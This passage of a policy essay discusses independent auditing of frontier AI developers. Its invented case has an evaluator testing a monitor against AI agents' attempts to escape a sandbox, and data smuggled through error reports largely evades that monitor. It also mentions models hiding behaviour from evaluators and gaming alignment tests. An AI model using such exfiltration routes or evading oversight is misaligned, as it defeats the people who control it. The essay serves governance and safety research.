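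Adan and colleagues object more fundamentally that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator can already get adequate access. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves. Across the cases, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access had at most partial independence.

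Better-funded evaluators have the same problem. Adan and colleagues say computing credits give an evaluator only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. METR is funded mainly by donations and can't accept any from frontier companies' employees. It could therefore survive without the companies' free tokens, but losing them would hurt its work.

### How much confidence an audit can give

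A reader also needs to know how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which they described in January 2026:

| Level | Length | Access | What the result can support | Rough cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several versions of a system, with some internal information | No glaring problems in the system examined, if the company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 | Yes |
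| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, safety documents, training-log samples, staff interviews | Sampled practices match the company's policies | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment would come to light | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
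| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and checks of the hardware | The company is not deceiving the auditor, even if it tries hard | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Even an AAL-2 audit would be unlikely to catch a company determined to cheat, so the audits available now mostly test whether honest companies are careful.

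METR's 11-week study at Anthropic resembled an AAL-2 audit in its length, interviews and use of internal documents, but it covered one question rather than the company's practices as a whole. Brundage and colleagues also expect accredited organisations to do AAL-2 audits, but nobody yet accredits frontier AI auditors in the way they propose.

The levels are meant to prevent what the paper calls abstraction errors, where an auditor is right about one part of a company and a reader applies the finding to the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot is well protected while the company uses a less restricted model internally. Or the company might give the chatbot a new tool a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

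Charnock and colleagues grade only access, on a scale with a similar name. At AL1, evaluators can query a model and see its outputs, but get little background information. AL2 adds substantial information and limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible words. AL3 gives evaluators comprehensive information and full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

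This scale would be useful in a contract, since "AL2" is easier to enforce than "appropriate access". It doesn't measure how trustworthy the result is, because a poor evaluator can have AL3 access. Time also matters. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

### What government evaluators have agreed on

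In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, published guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Under the guidance, third-party evaluators should decide why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and justify their choice of test before they begin. They should then write down the full procedure and record every change they make to it.

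This guidance is sensible, and an evaluator can follow it without an agreed limit on how dangerous a model may be. But it covers only tests that software can score, mostly of models' capabilities. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The network also warns that automation can skew testing towards whatever is easy to score. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results either, so two evaluators could both follow it and still disagree about whether a score is alarming.

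### Who would check the evaluators

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards. It could hold auditors to account, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation. In the meantime, they want companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for public reviews of audit quality.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an oversight body that would decide which evaluators qualify and for what kind of work, so that a group approved to test classroom tutors couldn't automatically assess cyberattacks. The body would inspect a mix of random evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. Evaluators would take proficiency tests, some hidden in their ordinary work. A separate administrator would collect compulsory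 fees from companies, choose the evaluator and pay it.

Koivula and Tlaie also propose a pooled fund, but they would have the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, start it. That would be quicker because the Forum already exists and needs no new law. Kalkar and colleagues would give companies no role in governing the fund, which is safer because an industry body that awards the contracts could favour lenient evaluators even if no company chose its own evaluator.

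The drawback of Kalkar and colleagues' plan is the number of institutions it needs. Besides the oversight body and the fund, it calls for an arbitrator for disputes over access, a panel for disputed findings, and bodies to certify people and validate methods. They accept that oversight must develop in stages. A staged approach seems essential, because Europe ran short of approved assessors partly while waiting for the authorities that were supposed to approve them.

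Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" but doesn't name a body to designate them. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department.

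### Seven requirements

The earlier cases suggest seven things an evaluator needs before technical standards exist. Each has a case where its absence did damage:

| Requirement | A case that lacked it | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A stated question and scope | Patients who heard that a hospital had passed could not tell what the inspectors had looked for | Exists in the better evaluators' reports, but the White House accord doesn't require it |
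| Adequate access | Boiler owners often let insurers see only the outside | Varies by contract |
| Demonstrated competence | Doctors relied on blood laboratories that nobody had tested | No regular proficiency test exists |
| Payment that doesn't depend on the result | Bond raters gave higher grades to profitable customers | Several evaluators refuse contingent fees, but companies still choose them |
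| Freedom to publish, or to disclose what is missing | A bank's auditor warned its directors but gave shareholders only a hint | Exists in some contracts |
| A second check on the evaluator | Gujarat's auditors could invent readings because hardly anyone re-measured | No routine check exists |
| Someone obliged to act on the result | Enron's auditor told the board about risky practices, and no director objected | No general duty exists |

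The seven items on this list are the minimum for giving readers good reason to believe an evaluator's result. No early assessor had all seven, and London's underwriters used the ship register for 70 years when it had few of them, so an evaluator can attract customers without all of them. We can learn more about what justifies belief in a result from the assessors that failed than from those that survived.

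Payment is the easiest requirement for an evaluator to satisfy on paper. Apollo Research generally asks its clients for a fair market fee, refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a client off that client's evaluation. These rules are worthwhile, but they don't remove the pressure to please a client who chooses the next evaluator.

The largest gaps are in evaluators' competence and the second check on their work, and evaluators could begin to fill both without waiting for a law. They could exchange models with planted faults, as blood laboratories once exchanged samples, and rerun parts of one another's tests. Companies would need to supply suitable models or give permission to use them. Small evaluators may also struggle to pay for the extra work.

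The duty to act is the hardest to arrange privately. The European Commission can order a provider to reduce a serious risk, but it doesn't have to respond to every bad report. Under the accord, a board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes problems. That may not be enough, since Enron's board had an audit committee and the company still committed fraud. It would help if the committee decided in advance which finding would trigger which action, since it's easier to agree to stop a project before anybody knows it has failed.

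### An invented engagement, from contract to report

Suppose a company called Alder runs AI agents on its own computers and blocks them from the internet. In its published safety policy, Alder promises that a monitor will flag at least 95% of the agents' attempts to get out, each within ten minutes. Alder hires Brook, a nonprofit evaluator, to check whether the monitor does this. No technical standard exists for such monitors, so Brook uses Alder's promise as the criterion.

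The contract names the agents and the monitor, and excludes Alder's research computers. Brook gets copies of the agents and the monitor, three months of logs, and private interviews with the monitoring staff. It receives a fixed $400,000 in advance, which also covers one retest, and agrees to take no other paid work from Alder for two years. As a result, Brook will lose some of its knowledge of Alder's systems but have less reason to please Alder. The contract also bars Alder from suing over conclusions it dislikes if Brook used reasonable methods to reach them.

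Brook's staff need to protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and researchers use codenames for the most sensitive projects. Brook copies this system and limits Alder's files to the five people on the job.

Before testing, Brook writes down what counts as an attempt, how many it will make and how it will score them. This follows *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for registering evaluation plans in advance, under which evaluators should document and justify later changes. Brook leaves a dated copy of the plan with a second evaluator, Cairn, so that Brook can't quietly drop a test that goes badly.

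Cairn also tests Brook by hiding ten escape attempts among 200 ordinary agent logs. Brook finds nine of them and raises one false alarm. This is reassuring about Brook's ability to read logs, but it doesn't show whether Brook can think of new ways to escape.

Brook then makes 400 attempts:

| How the agent tries to get out | Attempts | Flagged within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Connects directly | 100 | 99 |
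| Hides the request in a software installation | 100 | 97 |
| Asks another agent to do it | 100 | 96 |
| Puts data into routine error reports | 100 | 62 |
| All | 400 | 354 |

The monitor flagged 88.5% of the attempts, so Alder seems to have broken its promise. But if Brook had never thought of error reports, the figure would have been 97.3% and Alder would have passed. There is no agreed mixture of attempts, so Brook reports the four results separately in its summary. Brook can say with some confidence that the monitor is weak against one method, since the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate for that method runs from about 52% to 71%. Brook can't say whether another company's monitor is better, or whether 95% was a safe promise.

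Alder refuses to hand over one month of logs because they contain customers' data. Brook therefore reports that it could not establish how often real agents had tried to escape during that month. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding because otherwise a company could improve its result by withholding records.

Alder also has 14 days to request redactions, on grounds listed in the contract. It asks Brook to remove the exact format of the error reports, which could help an attacker, and Brook agrees. It also asks Brook to remove the figure of 62, arguing that the method is unrealistic. The contract doesn't allow redaction on that ground, so Brook keeps the figure and prints Alder's objection beside it. Brook also states in the report that it redacted one technical description and that the report's conclusions don't depend on it.

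Cairn repeats 40 of the error-report attempts on saved copies of the agents and the monitor. The monitor flags 23 of them, or 57.5%, which is close enough to Brook's 62% that chance could explain the difference. If it had flagged 39, someone would have had to find out what Brook did wrong.

Before the tests, Alder's board committee had agreed to stop agents from sending error reports if the monitor flagged fewer than 95% of attempts by any method. It now has to switch that function off. Alder's engineers change the monitor and ask for the retest. The new version flags 98 of 100 attempts of the original kind but only 81 of 100 when Brook splits the data across several error reports, so the committee keeps the function off.

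Brook publishes the first results and the retest together. It organises the report around the six kinds of context that *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends: who the auditor is, what the audit covered, the methods, the access and resources, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Under the last heading, Brook names Cairn and gives its own score on the hidden logs, including the attempt it missed.

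## When waiting for standards is the mistake, and when it is not

Brook could check Alder's monitor within months, using only Alder's own promise as the criterion. A committee that began writing a standard for such monitors on the same day might need three years. According to course slides from Standards Norway, the normal timetable at ISO, the international standards organisation, is 24 months to reach a draft that national members vote on and up to 36 months to publish. On the shortest path, a proposal goes straight to that vote, and the standard can appear in as little as nine months. An older ISO planning chart also includes a four-year extended track.

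### Ten doublings in 36 months

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI progress by models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for a task that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability, often 50%. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

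Task length therefore grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over m months. In 36 months it doubles ten times, which multiplies it by 1,024. If the trend held, 27 hours would become about 27,600 hours, or 14 years of full-time work, before the standard came out. The table also shows growth at seven months per doubling, the rate METR (2026) gives for its original data from 2019 to 2025.

| Period | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
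|---|---|---|
| 9 months (ISO's shortest path) | 6 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months (from vote to publication) | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 36 months (normal path) | 1,000 times | 35 times |
| 48 months (extended track) | 10,000 times | 116 times |

These figures are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a 10% change in either direction would put growth over 36 months between about 550 and 2,200 times.

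Task length is also an uneven measure of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a model that handles tasks a thousand times longer is not necessarily a thousand times more capable, let alone a thousand times more dangerous.

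Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam estimated from the benchmark trend were 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own internal work. The horizon on real work could still grow as fast as the benchmark horizon while lagging it by about five doublings, or 18 months, so the gap matters less here than its size suggests. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend from June to October. That would weaken the speed argument if it continued, but four months at one company is too little evidence to tell whether it will.

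The argument would still hold with the 35-fold growth that the slower rate gives. But it doesn't account for a committee updating its draft as it works. If the last serious revision comes just before the vote, models have 12 months rather than 36 to outgrow the text, and the thousandfold increase falls to about tenfold.

Even tenfold growth can make a test useless, because if every model completes all the tasks, the scores no longer distinguish between the models. METR released its first set of tasks in March 2025, revised it in January 2026 and added much longer tasks that November. Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate. In January 2026, METR had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

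Other kinds of standards age more slowly. A rule that evaluators must disclose gaps in their access will still make sense when models are far more capable. So will a limit on how much help a model may give with a biological weapon, though evaluators will need new tests to measure that help. The speed of AI progress is therefore a strong reason not to wait for agreed test methods, but it does little to justify putting off rules about evaluators.

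### A testing standard without tests

NIST, the US standards institute, is trying to speed up the writing of AI standards. In March 2025 it announced a project to write unusually complete drafts, called zero drafts, and hand them to the bodies that make consensus standards. NIST says that people it consulted wanted AI standards quickly but also wanted more kinds of expertise in them, two goals that are hard to combine.

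One of the project's two pilot topics is AI testing. NIST's *Outline* (2025) says that the draft will define terms and help organisations choose methods that suit their purpose, but will not be specific or technical, because the field is "developing too rapidly" and testing methods are in flux. At the end of July 2026, the testing draft was still an outline, while the other pilot topic, documentation, had a full public draft. NIST plans to submit the finished text to an American committee, which may propose it to ISO/IEC, where the usual consensus process would begin. According to slides by Dunietz, NIST hopes to save time by submitting its drafts at an advanced stage.

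NIST made a similar choice in a separate document, which was open for comment until 6 October 2026. The document gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

Keeping NIST's testing standard general is sensible, because a detailed one would probably be obsolete by the time it was published. But it means the formal process won't soon produce the detailed kind of standard that people usually have in mind when they propose waiting. An evaluator who waited for NIST's standard would still have to choose the tests.

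The detail in a standard has to come from practice. London's ship rules drew on decades of surveys, and Underwriters Laboratories wrote requirements after testing many similar products. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) expects the same for AI. In its comments on NIST's outline, it contrasts a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays with a general-purpose model. A committee can specify tests for the program fairly easily because its inputs, outputs and risks are well understood, but nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The Forum therefore wants separate guidance for general-purpose models, drawn from emerging practices, including third-party assessments.

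The Forum represents the companies whose practices would become the guidance, so a committee should want evidence from outsiders too. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early statement of the firm's strategy, argues that outside auditors can help write standards because they see several companies' systems, while each company usually sees only its own. Auditors have that advantage only if they have already started work.

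AI can't yet take over designing the tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. People still have to learn by trial and error which tests work, and postponing evaluations delays that learning.

But practice doesn't turn into standards on its own. Victorian boiler inspectors made their findings harder to use by leaving out site names. An AI evaluator that shares its findings only with its client contributes even less to future standards.

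### Cotra's case for evidence before verification

In a September 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra makes a different argument against rushing to audit. After that summer's incidents with AI agents, people in the industry were discussing how outsiders might audit whether companies followed their safety policies, or verify their promises to slow down. Cotra thinks these are valuable roles to aim for, but that other work has to come first.

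She starts from the premise that an auditor can verify a claim only if some finding would show it to be false. Alder's promise to flag 95% of escape attempts meets that condition, but the claim that "severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely" doesn't, because there is no agreement on what finding would refute it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

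Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI, so an auditor could confirm every claim a company makes and still miss the main danger.

She would rather have outsiders work as scientists, choosing a question about risk, forming hypotheses and looking for evidence however they can. Once they had published enough for researchers to agree on how large the risk is now and which safety practices work, that agreement could be the basis for technical standards, which she thinks the whole industry will probably need, in every country. Outside scientists would also bring different incentives to the discussion, since a catastrophe would harm them but they gain much less than company staff from moving fast.

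NIST's outline supports the distinction. In it, NIST notes that some objectives are too hard to turn into testable criteria, and that evaluators can often usefully study an abstract concept without fully reducing it to measurements.

### How much of the dispute remains

Cotra opposes premature verification, but she wants outside investigations to start now, and she cites METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in as an example. She and the people who want to start evaluating at once therefore agree that outsiders should be inside AI companies before technical standards exist.

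They may still disagree about narrow claims. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders can't currently confirm that the AI system they use is the one the inspectors tested. Tang compares this with computer operating systems, whose components have hash values, short codes calculated from a file that change if the file does. An evaluator could record the hash of the model it tests and later compare it with the hash of the released model. An auditor can verify the claim "This is the model Brook tested" now, and the claim is important because a perfect evaluation of a different model would be worthless to the user. Cotra's objection applies to broad claims about risk and is no reason to delay this check.

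Time is a harder problem for Cotra's position. Her *Science and speculation* (2026) notes that Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, 94 years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. AI researchers may settle their questions faster, but companies will release many models before then. Cotra wants companies to slow down as needed to manage their own safety, but somebody still has to judge, on incomplete evidence, whether a particular company has slowed down enough.

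Her case is strongest against the kind of audit the White House accord could produce, in which an outsider gives a board committee an opinion and nobody else sees the evidence. If the opinion is wrong, other scientists can't find the mistake. But evaluators can't always decide what to publish, as METR learned when Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on the pace of AI research.

The remaining dispute is mostly about how far anyone should rely on the results. An incorrect published measurement can mislead people, but other researchers can correct it. If a company drops its safeguards because of a wrongly favourable report, the mistake may cause harm before anyone notices.

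### When a pass is worse than no evaluation

Apollo Research argued in its strategy that audits don't have to catch every flaw to be worthwhile, because finding some reduces risk. It also listed false confidence among the limits of auditing. In some cases, that false confidence can outweigh the benefit of the flaws found.

Suppose one AI system in ten is dangerous, and a dangerous system released without precautions does one unit of harm. The company can take precautions that halve the harm, such as restricting who may use the system and monitoring what they do. If nobody evaluates the systems, the company releases them all with these precautions. The expected harm per system is:

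0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

Now an evaluator tests every system and catches a share c of the dangerous ones. The company blocks those that fail. It takes a pass as proof of safety and drops the precautions on the rest, so the expected harm becomes:

0.1 × (1 − c)

This is less than 0.05 only if c is more than 0.5. An evaluator who catches fewer than half of the dangerous systems makes things worse. If the company keeps the precautions after a pass, however, the harm is:

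0.1 × (1 − c) × 0.5

That is below 0.05 for any evaluator who catches anything at all. For 1,000 systems, 100 of them dangerous, the total harm would be:

| Share of dangerous systems caught | No evaluation, precautions kept | Evaluation, precautions dropped after a pass | Evaluation, precautions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 40% | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 80% | 50 | 20 | 10 |

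An evaluator who catches 40% of dangerous systems is still of some use. Of the 960 systems that pass, 60 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to about 6%. The harm comes from the company treating that 6% as zero.

The break-even point depends on how well the precautions work, not on the share of systems that are dangerous. If the precautions would have prevented 80% of the harm, the evaluator has to catch more than 80% of the dangerous systems to justify dropping the precautions for systems that pass. If the company drops them for only half of the systems that pass, the break-even point in the original example falls from a half to a third.

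The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- A blocked system does no harm, and the company doesn't make a superficial change and submit it again.
- No safe system fails. In reality, false alarms would deprive people of useful systems.
- The dangerous systems that the evaluator misses are no worse than those it catches. This is optimistic, because a model that can hide its behaviour from an evaluator may be more dangerous than one that can't.
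- The company would have taken the precautions if there had been no evaluation. If it would have taken none, any evaluator who catches something reduces the harm, even if a pass makes the company overconfident.

The example also assumes that c is known. Nobody knows c for real frontier models, and tests with planted faults probably overstate it. Until there is a better estimate, a company can't tell whether dropping its precautions after its model passes would increase or reduce the harm, so it should keep them.

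### Shopping for a pass, and tests that outlive their use

A company can make evaluation unreliable, even with good evaluators, by choosing which report to publish. Suppose three evaluators each catch 80% of dangerous systems, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the company hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report, a dangerous system is blocked only when all three catch it. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, barely above the break-even point. With a fourth evaluator, it falls to 41%.

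By contrast, three much weaker evaluators do well if failing any one evaluation blocks a release. If each independently catches only half of the dangerous systems, the chance that all three miss one is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5%. In practice, evaluators who use similar tests will miss many of the same systems, which makes shopping for a lenient evaluator less effective but also makes several opinions less valuable.

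Evaluators could make it harder for companies to shop for a favorable evaluator by recording each engagement in a public register before testing begins. If the register listed three engagements but only one report had been published, readers would know to ask about the other two. The register would not require a technical standard, but companies would have to accept that some unfinished or abandoned evaluations would become public.

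Starting early could also entrench weak methods. A test may become the usual one because it was available first, and companies may then train their models to do well on it, which Apollo Research calls overfitting to audits. Regulators can make the problem worse by writing the test into their rules. American officials did this with the conditions that hospitals had to meet, then left them largely unchanged for twenty years.

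An expiry date would limit the damage. A method could lapse after a year unless evaluators showed that it still worked. At the current pace, task length would still grow roughly tenfold in that year, so tests for abilities that improve quickly, such as hacking, may need to lapse sooner. However, expiry dates would make results from different years harder to compare.

### What each use of a report requires

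How much has to be settled before an evaluation depends on how people will use the report. The table assumes that the evaluator has adequate access and independence and meets the other minimum conditions for a believable result.

| Use of the report | What it needs as well | Can it come before technical standards? |
|---|---|---|
| Informing the public | Published scope, methods, evidence and gaps | Yes |
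| Delaying a release or adding precautions | A finding that another team can check | Yes |
| Supporting a release with precautions kept | A clear statement of what the evaluator did not test | Yes |
| Dropping precautions after a pass | A measured catch rate high enough to replace them | No |
| Ranking companies or holding them to one limit | Agreed methods, and agreed criteria for the limit | No |
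| Legal safe harbour | Agreed criteria and methods, and evidence that systems that pass cause less harm | No |

Public information can come before settled standards because readers can weigh it against other evidence. They need enough detail to do that, so a long list of measurements would be better than a bare "passed", even if nobody has agreed how to interpret the measurements.

Release decisions should treat evidence of a problem differently from evidence that there isn't one, because the first is easier to check. If an evaluator shows that a model can get past its monitor, another team can repeat the attempt, and the company has reason to delay the release even if nobody has agreed how to test monitors. If the evaluator finds no way past, the result depends on how hard and how skilfully it looked. The company can reasonably count that result in favour of releasing the model, but shouldn't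 remove the monitor because of it.

Stopping a release has downsides too, especially if the finding is a false alarm. The company should be able to respond, and a second team should repeat the key test, which may take days. In the meantime, a short delay is usually easier to reverse than a dangerous release.

A legal safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it has passed an assessment. This protection should wait longest for settled standards, because it weakens the company's reason to keep its precautions and leaves injured people with the losses when the evaluator makes a mistake. California's legislators removed such a protection from SB 813 but let courts consider certain audits as evidence. Courts can start using audits this way early, since the injured person's lawyers can challenge the evaluator's methods. The EU also ties legal protection to standards, granting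 a presumption of conformity to systems that meet harmonised standards, even though the late arrival of those standards helped delay its rules for high-risk systems.

A legislature that wants to offer a safe harbour later could write the conditions for it now. It might require evaluators to find at least 90% of planted faults in blind tests for two years running, and require evidence that systems that passed evaluation had fewer serious incidents than comparable systems that didn't. Companies and evaluators would then have a reason to collect that evidence, but no company would get the protection until the evidence existed.
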